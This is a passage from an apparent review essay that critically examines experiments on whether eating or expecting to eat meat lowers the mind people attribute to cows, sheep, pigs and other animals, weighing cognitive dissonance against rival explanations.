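The tree kangaroo experiment is the only one of these that separates the effect of an animal's death from the effect of its being eaten. Storms killed the animal in both the "accidental death" and the "collected meat" versions, and perceived suffering was lower only when people ate the body. But the animal died by falling out of a tree, so the result may not apply to animals killed in an abattoir. With about 20 people per version, the experiment could also have missed an effect of death as large as half a standard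 deviation.

A similar design would work for cows. One group could read about a cow that will go on grazing, another about a cow that vets will kill and bury because of a disease outbreak, and another about a cow bound for the supermarket. If people attributed as little mind to the cow killed over the outbreak as to the supermarket cow, killing alone would explain the drop. It would also help to add a group that sees only the photograph, because the grazing text mentions the company of other cows and may itself make people think of pleasure and contentment.

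## Does eating meat, or expecting to eat it, lower the mind people see?

Expecting to eat meat lowered students' ratings of an animal's mind in one experiment. In another, people who had just eaten beef thought a cow mattered less morally, but eating the beef affected how much mind they saw in the cow only indirectly, if at all. The psychologists Bastian, Haslam and Loughnan worked on both experiments.

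### Beef or nuts

Loughnan and colleagues gave some people dried beef and others dried nuts (beef jerky and cashews, according to Bratanova and colleagues). After eating, both groups answered questions about how much moral concern people should show for animals in general, the moral status of a cow, and whether a cow has the mental states needed to suffer.

People who had eaten beef felt less obligation towards animals and gave the cow a lower moral status. Eating beef only "indirectly" reduced the mental states they attributed to the cow. Later summaries often drop that word and say that eating beef made people think cows were less able to suffer.

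An indirect effect is the product of two links. Suppose, with invented numbers, that beef eaters rate the cow's moral status 1 point lower than nut eaters do, and that within each group, people who rate its moral status 1 point lower rate its mind 0.2 points lower. The indirect effect of beef is then to lower mind ratings by 1 × 0.2, or 0.2 points. The two groups' average mind ratings could still be almost equal. If beef eaters rated the cow's mind 0.15 points higher than nut eaters who gave it the same moral status, the averages would differ by only 0.05. Unlike the difference between the averages, the indirect effect depends on the researcher having correctly assumed that beef affects moral status, which then affects mind.

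Since the other judgments were all moral ones, the indirect path presumably ran from eating beef to lower moral standing, then to less perceived mind. Mind denial is supposed to work in the reverse order, with people doubting that the cow can suffer and therefore worrying less about it. Bratanova and colleagues used that second order in their model of the tree kangaroo, but neither model can show which order is right. The beef experiment is therefore better evidence that eating meat makes people withdraw moral concern than that it makes them deny minds.

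Bratanova and colleagues also point out that eating beef both gives people a reason to want to feel better about cows and makes them think of cows as food. Comparing beef with nuts can't separate these two effects.

### Roast lamb or an apple

The third experiment in the 2012 paper by Bastian and colleagues had a better comparison group, because everyone in it thought about meat and only some expected to eat it. The procedure was elaborate:

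1. Students came for a study of "consumer behavior". First, supposedly for a separate pilot study, they rated either a cow or a sheep on 18 mental capacities. The description said that the animal lived on a farm and spent most of its time eating grass.
2. They worked on an unrelated task for about 20 minutes.
3. The experimenters showed them a list of foods, several of them meat, and said that anyone who continued would have to eat whatever they were asked to. The alternative was to spend 15 minutes crossing out the letter *e* in a passage, a task the researchers had chosen because it was boring.
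4. Those who continued received a sheet with an essay topic and a food. Everyone had to describe how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket shelf. One group would then taste that meat and the other would taste apples.
5. An experimenter put a bowl of apples and a plate of roast meat with rosemary and garlic on the table, and the students wrote their essays in full view of the food.
6. The experimenter went to fetch plates and cutlery, and asked the students to fill in another "pilot" questionnaire in the meantime. They rated the animal they had just written about, so a student who had started with a cow now rated a sheep. Then they reported their mood.

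When the experimenter came back, the students learned what the study was about. The ratings therefore show the effect of expecting to eat meat, not of eating it.

Of the 128 students, eight dropped out because they didn't want to eat meat. They left before anyone knew which food they would get, so this can't have made the two groups different. The rest could have chosen another task, so they had freely agreed to eat meat, which should make any dissonance stronger.

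| Food the students expected | First rating | Second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef or lamb | 4.31 | 4.03 | –0.28 |
| Apples | 4.40 | 4.38 | –0.02 |

A drop of 0.28 is equivalent to every student taking one point off five of the 18 capacities. The drop was 0.26 points larger in the meat group than in the apple group (*p* = 0.009). The published test gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.46 for that difference. The true effect could therefore be well below the 0.15 to 0.22 points that most of the reminder experiments found, or about twice as large.

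Scientific American's *Carnivores Make Low Estimates of Animal Minds* described the meat group's assessments as "much more conservative". At the second rating, the groups differed by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, and 0.09 points of that difference were there at the start.

This design avoids two weaknesses of the reminder experiments. The apple group also rated a second animal, so if ratings fell simply because an animal came second, they should have fallen in that group too. The students were also less likely to work out what the researchers wanted, since the first rating seemed to belong to a different study and nobody was presented with the two foods as alternatives. When the experimenters questioned them afterwards, no student guessed the purpose.

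The apple group's result is still puzzling. These students had just described how a living animal becomes packaged meat, yet their ratings barely moved, whereas a single sentence about an abattoir had been enough to shift them in the same team's previous experiment. Bastian and colleagues suggest two reasons. The abattoir text used the words "killed" and "butchered", while the essay writers could skip the unpleasant parts. Being given an apple may also have let students stop thinking of themselves as meat eaters for a while. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the result.

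There may have been another relevant experiment. Bratanova and colleagues, who cited the paper before it was published, describe a study in which people thought about the origins of either meat or vegetables. Those who thought about meat showed less moral concern for the animals. The published paper doesn't include this study, so nobody can compare its results with those from the apple group.

Someone about to eat the roast lamb on the table also has more reason to think about how it will taste, and that alone may explain the difference between the groups, without any discomfort. Bratanova and colleagues made the same argument about the tree kangaroo.

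### Did seeing less mind make students feel better?

Bastian and colleagues also claim that lowering the ratings relieved the students' discomfort. Of the paper's claims, this one bears most directly on mind *denial*, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

Students expecting meat reported slightly more negative feelings than those expecting apples (2.03 against 1.84), but chance could easily explain the difference (*p* = 0.321). The researchers say they wouldn't expect a difference, because students had already had the opportunity to lower their ratings, and so feel better, before reporting their mood. But a worse mood in the meat group would also have fitted the theory, as discomfort the students hadn't got rid of, so comparing the groups' moods doesn't test the theory.

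The claim rests instead on the finding that students whose ratings fell more tended to feel a little less bad (*r* = –0.19, *p* = 0.035). This correlation accounts for about 4% of the variation in negative mood.

The researchers then combined two links, as in the beef experiment. Students who expected meat lowered their ratings by 0.26 points more than those who didn't. Each extra point of drop went with a negative mood score 0.45 points lower, after adjusting for the expected food. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of about –0.12, meaning slightly less bad feeling. The paper prints the 95% interval, which only just excludes zero, as 0.01 to 0.25. The coefficients imply a negative effect, so the interval should probably run from –0.25 to –0.01.

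The experiment doesn't establish that expecting to eat meat made the students uncomfortable in the first place. The meat group's mood was 0.19 points worse. If lowering the ratings improved it by 0.12, then expecting meat must have worsened it by about 0.31 in other ways. This 0.31 would be the discomfort that mind denial is supposed to relieve, but a rough calculation from the published statistics gives it a *p*-value of about 0.11.

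### Why the mood result leaves the cause open

The researchers randomly assigned which food each student would expect, so the food can explain why one group's ratings fell more than the other's. The experiment also found a link between lower ratings and better mood, but this is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control how far each student lowered the rating.

The analysis could produce a significant indirect effect even if nobody felt better *because* of how they rated a sheep. Suppose some of the students expecting lamb love it. Seeing the plate cheers them up and gets them thinking about dinner, and they rate the sheep's mind half a point lower than they otherwise would. The others are squeamish, so they feel slightly ill and don't change their ratings. Lower ratings would then go with better moods.

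Guilt could also affect how students judge the animal's mind, since a student who already feels guilty may be quicker to think of what a sheep can feel. Asking about the animal before mood in the questionnaire doesn't do much to rule this out, because the guilt may have started when the plate arrived, several minutes before the student could report it.

The correlation of –0.19 also combines both groups. If the dissonance account is right, the link should appear mainly among students expecting meat, because those about to eat an apple have little discomfort about lamb to relieve. Bastian and colleagues don't give separate figures for the two groups.

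A more direct test would vary when people get the chance to deny the sheep a mind. Everyone would expect to eat lamb, but half would rate the sheep's mind before reporting their mood and half afterwards. If giving a lower rating brings relief, the people who rated first should feel better on average. However, answering questions about a sheep's pain could itself upset people, which would complicate the result.

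### Slaughter pictures and mood

Tan and colleagues looked for the same correlation in their two studies of slaughter pictures. Their results have the opposite sign because of the scoring. In the first study, they subtracted each person's rating of the animal in the field from their rating of the animal at slaughter. Someone who rated the animal 5 in the field and 4.5 at slaughter would score –0.5, so more denial means a lower score. A positive correlation with negative mood therefore means that people who denied more felt less bad, the same pattern the 2012 paper reports as –0.19. Tan and colleagues describe their second result as matching the 2012 one, so its sign presumably has the same meaning.

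A positive number in this table always means that more denial went with less bad feeling. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the correlations and sample sizes.

| Study | People | Correlation | 95% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues, meat or apples | 120 | 0.19 | 0.01 to 0.36 | 0.035 |
| Tan and colleagues, first study | About half of 311 | 0.14 | –0.01 to 0.28 | 0.068 |
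| Tan and colleagues, second study | 232 | 0.20 | 0.07 to 0.32 | 0.002 |

The 0.14 and the 0.20 are compatible with each other and with the original figure, although Tan and colleagues count the first as a failure to replicate and the second as a success. Together, the three figures suggest a weak but probably real link.

The 0.14 figure comes only from people who saw the animal in the field first. The link was also non-significant among those who saw the slaughter first, and in the whole sample, where a correlation of about 0.11 would have been significant. These results are less damaging than they look, because the researchers measured mood only once, at the end, so people who began with the slaughter picture reported their feelings after looking at a peaceful field.

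The second study measured mood before and after the reminder of slaughter, and correlated denial with the change in mood. This is an improvement because it rules out the possibility that generally gloomy people just rate animals differently. It still doesn't show what caused what. Someone upset by the slaughter picture may therefore credit cows with more feeling, while someone who hardly looks at it may neither get upset nor credit cows with more feeling.

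These studies also can't show whether expecting to eat meat matters. Everyone had chosen a meat dish to cook in the coming week, so there was no comparison group like the one that expected to eat apples.

### Has anyone repeated the eating experiments?

An online atlas of replications hosted by the open-science group FORRT lists only one replication of the 2012 paper by Bastian and colleagues, by Jacobs and colleagues. Jacobs and colleagues left the third study for others to attempt, because the first two were simpler and suited an online sample. Their conclusion that people are *motivated* to deny animals' minds therefore goes beyond what they tested, since the third study was the one designed to vary the motive. Replicating it would require a laboratory, roast meat and, with the original design, about 140 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a between-group difference of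 0.18 points in the drop, two-thirds of the original difference.

Other researchers have since served people meat to study the reverse influence, how beliefs about animals affect eating. In the first study of *Affective Beliefs Influence the Experience of Eating Meat* (2016), participants tasted identical samples of beef jerky, one paired with a description of a factory farm and the other with a description of a humane farm. They enjoyed the "factory-farmed" sample less, ate less of it and would have paid less for it. Tasting both may have exaggerated the contrast, so in a second study the researchers gave each person only one sample. The jerky results don't contradict mind denial, but they suggest that any defences meat eaters have against unwelcome thoughts about animals don't block all of the unpleasantness.

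Shimoyama, Kume and colleagues (2026), in *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, showed 1,094 people two videos of a swaying edible figure made from gelatin and apple juice. In one it held a conversation, and in the other it made sounds like a baby's. Viewers saw more agency in the talking figure and more experience in the babyish one. But how much mind they saw was not significantly related to how guilty or reluctant they thought they would feel about eating it. The figure was not an animal and nobody ate it, and viewers may have rated its "mind" as they would a cartoon character's, without believing that anything could hurt it.

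## Is cognitive dissonance the right explanation?

Cognitive dissonance can explain most results from experiments in which people are reminded of slaughter or expect to eat meat. A simpler explanation, that thinking of an animal as food draws attention away from its mind, accounts for these results about as well. The dissonance account requires people to feel uncomfortable before they deny an animal's mind, and few researchers have measured that discomfort.

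Suppose that Tom, who eats lamb most weeks, reads about a sheep on its way to an abattoir. The dissonance account of what happens next has six links:

1. Tom has a commitment to eating lamb, either as a habit or because he has just ordered it.
2. He believes that harming animals is wrong.
3. The text reminds him that his lamb comes from an animal that somebody kills.
4. The clash makes him uncomfortable.
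5. He comes to think that sheep have less of a mind.
6. He feels better.

Experimenters have varied people's commitment to eating meat, by having some students expect to eat lamb and others apples, and whether people are reminded that meat comes from animals. They have also measured the drop in how much of a mind people attribute to the animal. There is much less evidence for discomfort and relief, mainly weak correlations with mood. None of these experiments varied the belief that harming animals is wrong, although the dissonance account implies that someone without that belief has no conflict to resolve.

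Theorists also disagree about why the clash is uncomfortable. Festinger thought inconsistency was unpleasant in itself. Bastian and Loughnan (2017), in *Resolving the meat-paradox*, argue that meat threatens a person's view of himself as good. If they are right, Tom should be less bothered by lamb that someone else has ordered.

### Clearing the way for action

Bastian and his co-authors rely on the action-based model, a newer version of the theory that the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones helped develop. It holds that conflicting thoughts make it harder to act. After someone torn between two flats signs for one, they tend to think better of it and worse of the other. Psychologists call this the "spreading of alternatives". The change makes it easier to go ahead and move in, and the Harmon-Joneses found that the effect was stronger when people were in a frame of mind to act. In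 the same way, a student served roast lamb can eat it more easily if she thinks that sheep understand very little.

The model implies that denying minds should strengthen people's commitment to meat as well as make them feel better. Bastian and Loughnan cite a 2007 experiment in which people who believed they had killed some bugs went on to kill more if they saw bugs as similar to themselves. The extra killing was associated with a better mood. Nobody has shown the equivalent with lamb. The roast-lamb experiment ended before the students ate anything, so it couldn't show whether those who had lowered their ratings ate more readily.

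In *Dealing With the Meat Paradox*, Buttlar and Walther (2019) tested another implication, that an unrelated conflict should also push people to sort out their feelings about meat. They had 92 German omnivores write about either their own death or watching television. The participants then saw pictures of food, each followed by a word to classify as positive or negative as fast as possible. People should respond faster to a positive word after seeing a picture of something they like.

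The responses of people who had written about death suggested a more favourable view of plant-based dishes (*p* = 0.028) and perhaps a less favourable view of meat (*p* = 0.079). The spreading of alternatives seems to predict the opposite, since a committed meat eater should come to like meat more. Buttlar and Walther had expected what they found, though, and suggest that omnivores under pressure disguise how much they endorse meat. I find this unconvincing, because participants also rated the dishes openly, where a liking for meat would have been easiest to hide, and those ratings didn't differ between the two groups.

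### Why most dinners cause no discomfort

Most people eat meat without visible distress, which a theory based on discomfort has to explain. Bastian and colleagues acknowledged this in 2012 and suggested that people gradually stop feeling the conflict after resolving it many times. Bastian and Loughnan expanded this suggestion into an account of how habit and culture hide the conflict.

In Bastian and Loughnan's account, people begin with deliberate defences. They can play down the harm, for instance by denying that animals have much of a mind, play down their own responsibility, or protect their self-image. Bastian and Loughnan call this a "cascade of denial", in which one defence takes over when another fails. For example, someone who is sure that sheep feel little doesn't need to argue that people must eat meat to survive.

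Habit then makes these defences less necessary. Bastian and Loughnan mention a study in which people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate just as much when it was stale. A habitual meat eater in a burger restaurant may likewise order without thinking about where the burger came from. Other people see him eating contentedly, conclude that he has no qualms, and keep quiet about their own. Businesses put slaughterhouses in remote places and sell meat without eyes or faces. Families build celebrations around a turkey or a leg of lamb, so refusing it looks like rejecting the family. The conflict returns only when something exposes it, such as a child's question or a pig's head in a butcher's window.

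In *A Matter of Preparation*, Buttlar, Hahn and Chambon (2025) provide some evidence that the appearance of meat affects how people respond to it. They analysed the reactions of 1,189 American omnivores who had each seen one picture of a meat dish. The meat was either raw or cooked, and either in recognisable pieces or chopped, minced or otherwise processed. People felt less compassion when the meat was cooked and when it was cut up. Cooking also reduced disgust, anger and the feeling of being conflicted.

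These results fit the idea that preparation hides the animal, but the drop in conflict came from cooking, and raw chicken is unappetising regardless of how people feel about chickens. Cutting up the meat is a better test because it disguises the animal without making the meat safer to eat. The researchers don't report that cutting it up made people feel less conflicted.

The larger claim about culture is harder to test. Bastian and Loughnan accept that there are often good economic reasons for building slaughterhouses far from towns, and an arrangement that spares people discomfort may not have arisen for that purpose. The claim also risks explaining every outcome. If meat eaters feel bad, they have dissonance, and if they feel fine, habit and culture have prevented it. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure separately how strong people's habits are, or study people whom culture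 doesn't shield, such as farmers and abattoir workers. Bastian and Loughnan expect these groups to rely more on active defences such as mind denial. Even if they do, the reason may be that people who never saw much mind in animals are more willing to take these jobs.

### Before and after the order

Ambivalence means holding positive and negative evaluations of the same thing at once. Many writers on meat use the word interchangeably with dissonance, but the review *Disentangling the Meat Paradox* separates them. It says people experience ambivalence when they notice inconsistencies within an attitude, and dissonance when they notice that an attitude conflicts with a commitment. Buttlar, Pauer and van Harreveld (2025) combine the two in a general theory in *The model of ambivalent choice and dissonant commitment*. In this theory, a diner who likes lamb but dislikes slaughter is ambivalent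 while reading the menu, and the same thoughts produce dissonance once he has ordered the lamb.

The distinction matters because someone who hasn't yet chosen can settle the conflict either way. In *Meating Conflict*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2022) propose that the wish to escape ambivalence leads people to eat less meat. In *Two Sides of the Same Fence*, Buttlar, Pauer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,028 people, from omnivores with no thought of changing their diet to long-standing vegetarians and vegans. Ambivalence was higher among omnivores who were closer to giving up meat, and lower among people who had already given it up, especially those well settled in their new diet. Different people were at each stage, so the survey can't show that ambivalence made anyone quit, but it suggests that conflict about meat often accompanies change rather than denial.

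It isn't obvious which kind of conflict the mind-denial experiments produced. The students facing roast lamb had agreed to eat it, so theirs would count as dissonance. In the reminder experiments by Bastian and colleagues and by Jacobs and colleagues, nobody had to choose anything. Counting a lifelong diet as a commitment would make almost every omnivore committed all the time, and the distinction would then explain little. Tan and colleagues asked people to choose a meat dish to cook that week, but the slaughter pictures lowered their mind ratings by about as much as a sentence of text had lowered the ratings of people who had chosen nothing. This comparison gives no clear sign that a fresh commitment strengthens mind denial, although the studies also differed in other ways.

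*Measuring the Meat Paradox* (Buttlar and Walther, 2018) is a rare attempt to measure the conflict itself. The researchers asked 32 omnivores and 32 vegetarians or vegans to judge pictures of food as positive or negative by moving a computer mouse from the bottom of the screen to one of the top corners. When people feel drawn to both answers, their path tends to bend towards the one they reject. For meat dishes, the omnivores' paths bent more than the other group's (0.10 against 0.04 on the study's measure). The groups did not clearly differ on plant-based dishes.

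All participants then rated whether animals in general have ten emotions and mental capacities, on a scale from –100 to 100. Vegetarians and vegans gave ratings about 18 points higher than omnivores did. This gap was clear among people who showed medium or high ambivalence about meat, and absent among those who showed little. The researchers conclude that conflicted omnivores deny animals' minds to cope.

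The published coefficients complicate this conclusion. One standard deviation more ambivalence went with ratings about 8 points lower among omnivores but about 6 points higher among vegetarians and vegans, who therefore contributed nearly as much to the pattern as the omnivores did. Perhaps vegetarians who are still tempted by meat remind themselves why they gave it up. That would fit the action-based model, with a commitment to avoiding meat in place of a commitment to eating it, but the researchers hadn't set out to test this explanation.

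In this study, omnivores who felt more conflicted denied animals' minds more. In the mood studies, people who denied more felt slightly less bad. Dissonance theory allows for both, because conflict is supposed to prompt denial, which is then supposed to relieve the conflict. But since the theory fits a correlation in either direction, neither result gives it much support.

### Explanations that need no discomfort

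Moral disengagement is the closest rival explanation to dissonance. Albert Bandura, who developed the idea, included euphemisms and blaming an authority among its forms. Bastian and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with it, but they prefer dissonance because they see moral disengagement as a way of excusing acts that society condemns, and society approves of eating meat. Bastian and Loughnan add that Bandura describes a "cold, cognitive" process, while in their own account an unpleasant feeling pushes people to change their beliefs.

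Mind ratings alone can't show whether discomfort is necessary for mind denial, but a 1974 dissonance experiment suggests a way to test this. Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave people a harmless pill before having them write an essay against their own opinion. People who choose to write such an essay usually shift their opinion towards it, but those who expected the pill to make them tense hardly did, apparently because they blamed the pill for their discomfort. If such a pill also stopped people from lowering their ratings of sheep's minds, that would be good evidence that discomfort causes mind denial.

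Bastian and colleagues take two other rival explanations more seriously: that describing an animal's body as a product leads people to see the animal as an object, and that people see less mind in any victim of harm. The researchers reply to both that ratings barely changed among the students who expected to eat apples.

This is a good reply to the idea about objects, since these students had just written an essay about that use of an animal's body. But students who left out the killing may not have been thinking about a victim, so it is a poor reply to the idea about victims.

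The tree kangaroo is better evidence here, because reading that storms killed it did not make people think it less able to suffer. Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) found the opposite effect in *The Harm-Made Mind*, with people seeing more mind in robots, corpses and patients in a vegetative state if somebody had deliberately harmed them.

The comparison with students expecting apples doesn't rule out Bratanova and colleagues' explanation, attention to food, because only the students expecting lamb had much reason to think about how lamb tastes. Attention to food also accounts for the tree kangaroo result. Dissonance explains that result poorly, because the readers had no part in the animal's death and would never eat it.

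In their 2017 paper, Bastian and Loughnan, who both worked on the tree kangaroo experiment, treat classifying an animal as food as one way people reduce dissonance. It may well do so, but if the label lowers perceived suffering by itself, relief from dissonance is a by-product of the lower rating and doesn't explain it.

People may hold some beliefs about farm animals without having a motive to. Children, including future vegetarians, hear that sheep are stupid and pigs are dirty long before they make decisions about food. This would explain why the vegetarians in the study by Hankins and colleagues also rated food animals below similar animals that people don't eat. It doesn't explain why someone's opinion of sheep would change within a few minutes, unless the word "abattoir" brings the old stereotype to mind. Bastian and Loughnan suggest that such beliefs may have grown out of earlier generations'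 efforts to feel comfortable eating meat, though this would be very hard to check.

The last possibility is that participants guess what the experimenter wants. This could produce the drop in the reminder experiments, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the roast lamb or tree kangaroo results.

In this table, "yes" means that the explanation predicts the result.

| Explanation | Reminder lowers meat eaters' ratings | Expecting lamb lowers ratings but expecting apples doesn't | Reminder leaves vegetarians' ratings unchanged | Unfamiliar animal seems to suffer less once it is food | People who deny more feel less bad |
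|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Moral disengagement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ambivalence | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attention to food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No prediction |
| Animal as object | Yes | No | No | Yes | No prediction |
| Less mind in any victim | Yes | Unclear | No | No | No prediction |
| Learned beliefs | No | No | Yes | Unclear | No prediction |
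| Guessing the purpose | Yes | No | Unclear | No | No prediction |

Attention to food best explains the first four results. Dissonance better explains the fifth, but the link with mood is weak and could have other causes. More than one explanation can be true. Someone might see less mind in a sheep because he is thinking about dinner, and then keep that view because it is comfortable.

### Do vegetarians show the effect?

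According to the dissonance account, a reminder of slaughter shouldn't lower vegetarians' opinion of sheep, because vegetarians have no commitment to eating lamb. Jacobs and colleagues add that the reminder might even raise it, if vegetarians want to acknowledge the moral standing of animals that people exploit. Only a drop would therefore count against the theory.

The main evidence is still that the vegetarian students' ratings in the 2012 paper didn't change. Jacobs and colleagues describe this as a pilot study. Bastian and colleagues conclude from it that vegetarians don't need to deny animals' minds.

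Even without the differences between the two samples, 57 vegetarians would be too few to settle the matter. The margin of error on the vegetarians' change is roughly plus or minus 0.15 to 0.2 points. The data therefore barely rule out, if at all, the 0.15-point drop that Jacobs and colleagues found among meat eaters. Detecting a 0.15-point difference between the two groups' changes would take about 175 people in each group, assuming they answered as consistently as people in the replication.

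In 2022, Urban and colleagues, a Czech team, registered a replication meant to make this comparison, but the registration contains no results. The only replication in the FORRT atlas, by Jacobs and colleagues, excluded vegetarians.

Leach, Sutton and colleagues, in *Are We Smart Enough to Remember How Smart Animals Are?*, tested people's memory a few minutes after they read statements about either dogs or pigs. Half the statements suggested that the animal has a mind, and half suggested that it lacks one. The 251 vegetarians and vegans recalled more of the evidence for a mind than of the evidence against it, about equally for both animals. The 254 meat eaters did much the same for dogs but not for pigs. The difference between the groups in how they treated the two animals was small but statistically significant (*p* = 0.011).

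When the article was about pigs in slaughterhouses, another 125 vegetarians and vegans still recalled more of the evidence for a mind, and meat eaters favoured it less (*d* = 0.61). When asked which statements they had seen before, meat eaters were also less inclined to think they had seen evidence of a mind (*d* = 0.40). A motive to eat pork would produce this pattern, which is harder to fake than a rating. But the two diet groups took part in separate experiments, and when dogs were compared with pigs, diet made a clear difference only to unprompted recall, not to which statements people thought they had seen. After a week, vegetarians too had become less inclined to think they had seen evidence of a mind, which a wish to go on eating pork can't explain.

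Vegetarians also differ from omnivores in more than their commitment to meat. In a second study, Hankins and colleagues asked 146 people about the moral standing of rats, skunks, snakes, wasps and spiders, which few people in Britain want to eat. Vegetarians and vegans scored these animals about 4 points higher than omnivores did, on a scale from 4 to 28, even after the researchers adjusted for how much mind people saw in them. This broader concern for animals may explain any difference in how vegetarians and omnivores react to a sheep on its way to the abattoir.

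Even a large study that found no effect in vegetarians would not rule out the attention-to-food explanation, because people who never eat lamb are unlikely to think about how it tastes. People who gave up meat on medical advice and still miss it would make a better comparison. They no longer have a habit to defend, but the word "lamb" may still make them hungry. If their ratings fell after a reminder of slaughter, attention to food would explain it better than dissonance.

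## How do meat eaters treat evidence that food animals think and feel?

Meat eaters who read that pigs are intelligent mostly believe it, but it changes their own view of pigs' moral importance less than they expect it to change someone else's. Those keenest on meat are also slightly less interested in reading about intelligent pigs. It is harder to determine whether meat eaters' beliefs about pigs are wrong, and researchers who have tried have found people both overestimating and underestimating pigs' minds.

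### Clever pigs and clever tapirs

The experiments on cows and sheep measured whether people lower their opinion of an animal's mind. In *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) asked what happens when people can't easily do that because they have just read about the animal's intelligence.

Their first study used an invented animal that nobody eats. 59 Americans imagined that scientists on another planet had discovered "trablans". For 31 of them, the trablans were good at solving problems, and for the other 28 they were very bad at it. One scientist then suggested eating the trablans, although the expedition had enough food. On average, people rated the moral standing of the intelligent trablans at 5.17 out of 7 and that of the unintelligent ones at 3.73 (*d* = 0.84). Two people in the first group voted to hunt them, compared with 11 in the second.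 How much meat people ate made little difference.

The second study compared trablans with pigs and with tapirs, which people eat in parts of Asia and South America. Each of 143 British pork eaters read a description of one of the three animals as either clever or stupid compared with dogs. Only the animal's name differed between the three animals' descriptions. Participants then read that people farm the animal for food, and rated from 0 to 100 how bad and how guilty they would feel about eating it. Next they read that farmers often abuse the animal, and rated how bad and how guilty they felt about its treatment and how wrong it is to eat it. The average of the five ratings was the measure of the animal's moral standing.

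In the third study, 117 people in Britain read either that pigs are cleverer than dogs or that they are less clever. Some, all of them pork eaters, gave their own reactions. Others predicted how "John", a dog owner whose favourite food is bacon, would react to the same information.

| Study | Whose reaction, to which animal | Clever | Not clever | Difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Own, to pigs | 52.7 | 43.7 | 9.0 | 0.196 |
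| Second | Own, to tapirs | 78.3 | 62.2 | 16.1 | 0.023 |
| Second | Own, to trablans | 77.2 | 54.4 | 22.8 | < 0.001 |
| Third | Own, to pigs | 42.9 | 33.5 | 9.5 | 0.14 |
| Third | John's, to pigs | 59.6 | 29.3 | 30.3 | < 0.001 |

Piazza and Loughnan's second study doesn't establish their conclusion that people disregard an animal's intelligence when they eat that animal themselves. The effect of intelligence was significant for tapirs and trablans but not for pigs, but the difference in effect between the animals was not significant (*p* = 0.319). The 95% interval for pigs runs from about –5 to 23 points, which easily includes the effect for tapirs. The text also changed people's opinion of pigs' intelligence less (2.7 points out of 7, compared with about 3.4 for the other two), probably because British readers already had some idea how clever pigs are.

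Intelligence probably matters for pigs too, but less. Pooling the two results for people's own reactions to pigs gives an effect of about 9 points, with an interval from roughly 0 to 18 and a *p*-value of about 0.05.

The second study found a clearer difference, with people giving a clever pig a moral standing of 53 and an equally clever tapir 78. The label "food" can't explain this by itself, because all three animals were food for somebody. But British readers know the taste of bacon and have probably never tasted tapir, so attention to taste could still contribute to the gap. The questions may also have widened it, since someone who eats bacon every week without guilt can reasonably predict that they won't feel guilty about eating a pig.

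In the third study, intelligence had a reliably larger effect on John's predicted reactions than on people's own (*p* = 0.018). Piazza and Loughnan found the same pattern when they combined two earlier online studies with 168 participants. But participants were predicting John's feelings, not judging what he eats. A story about a man who discovers that pigs are clever suggests that the discovery will trouble him, and people may overestimate how much such facts move others. It would be more informative to ask participants how wrong they themselves think it is for John to eat pigs.

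These results also complicate the idea of mind denial. In the second study, pork eaters who read about clever pigs rated the animal's intelligence at about 5.6 out of 7, the same as those who read about clever tapirs. They accepted the evidence but still gave pigs less moral standing. Apparently people don't need to deny that pigs are clever to feel fairly comfortable eating them. They may still play down pigs' capacity to suffer, which the studies didn't ask about.

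### Looking away

People can also avoid the evidence. Psychologists use the term "strategic ignorance" for avoiding information because it would be unwelcome. In *Unpalatable truths*, Leach, Piazza and colleagues (2022) ran five studies to test whether people who are more committed to meat avoid information about the minds of food animals. They measured commitment by agreement with seven statements, such as "I don't want to eat meals without meat."

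People in the first study said whether they would rather not know about food animals' sentience. In the next two, pork eaters rated their interest in scientific articles about pigs and dogs, some suggesting that the animals are intelligent and others that they are not.

The last two studies measured behaviour. Participants thought they were giving their impressions of a website, which showed a scientific article in one study and an online butcher's shop in the other. As they moved between pages, pop-ups appeared with information about what an animal can think or feel. Some people saw information about food animals and others about dogs, cats or horses. The researchers timed how long people took to close the pop-ups.

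A negative number in this table means that people more committed to meat showed less interest or closed the window sooner. The first figure is a correlation, and the others are standardised coefficients, which have roughly the same meaning here.

| Measure | Meat eaters | Link for food animals | Link for pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to avoid information about sentience | 311 | 0.26 | No comparison |
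| Interest in articles about intelligent animals | 429 | –0.15 | –0.01 |
| Time before closing pop-ups | 707 | –0.17 | 0.04 |

These links are weak. A correlation of 0.17 means that, of two meat eaters picked at random, the more committed one would close a food-animal pop-up sooner about 55 times in 100. Even committed meat eaters weren't hostile to the subject, and participants overall preferred articles about intelligent animals to ones about unintelligent animals. The pop-ups also linked to further information, but only 42 of the 707 people clicked a link, and commitment to meat didn't clearly predict who did.

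The comparison with pets suggests that keen meat eaters aren't just less interested in animals, since commitment to meat didn't predict less interest in clever dogs. It also didn't reduce interest in articles about unintelligent pigs (0.07), which suggests that they aren't just less interested in pigs either. The difference between the articles about intelligent and unintelligent pigs was significant when the researchers combined both studies, but it fell just short of significance in the larger study alone, which had 335 of the 429 people. The pop-up studies can't be used to test this because none of the pop-ups described an animal as unintelligent.

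Distaste is harder to rule out. People who love pork have more pleasure to lose from thinking about the pig, so they might close the window for the same reason they wouldn't read about tapeworms over lunch. This would count as strategic ignorance under Leach and colleagues' definition, which leaves open whether the avoidance is deliberate, but it wouldn't require any moral conflict.

Another problem is that the pop-up studies measured people's commitment to meat after showing them the pop-ups. Someone who spent a minute reading about how pigs plan might then have felt less keen on pork and said so. That would produce the pattern the researchers found, a link for pigs and none for dogs, even if nobody was avoiding information. This explanation is less likely for the first study, which varied the order of its two questionnaires, but that study measured only what people said they wanted to know.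 Measuring commitment a week before the pop-ups would rule out this explanation.

### Wrong by what standard?

Calling a low rating "denial" suggests that it is too low, but ratings out of 7 have no correct value to compare them with. Later experiments may change the evidence even for a specific claim, such as that pigs recognise themselves in mirrors.

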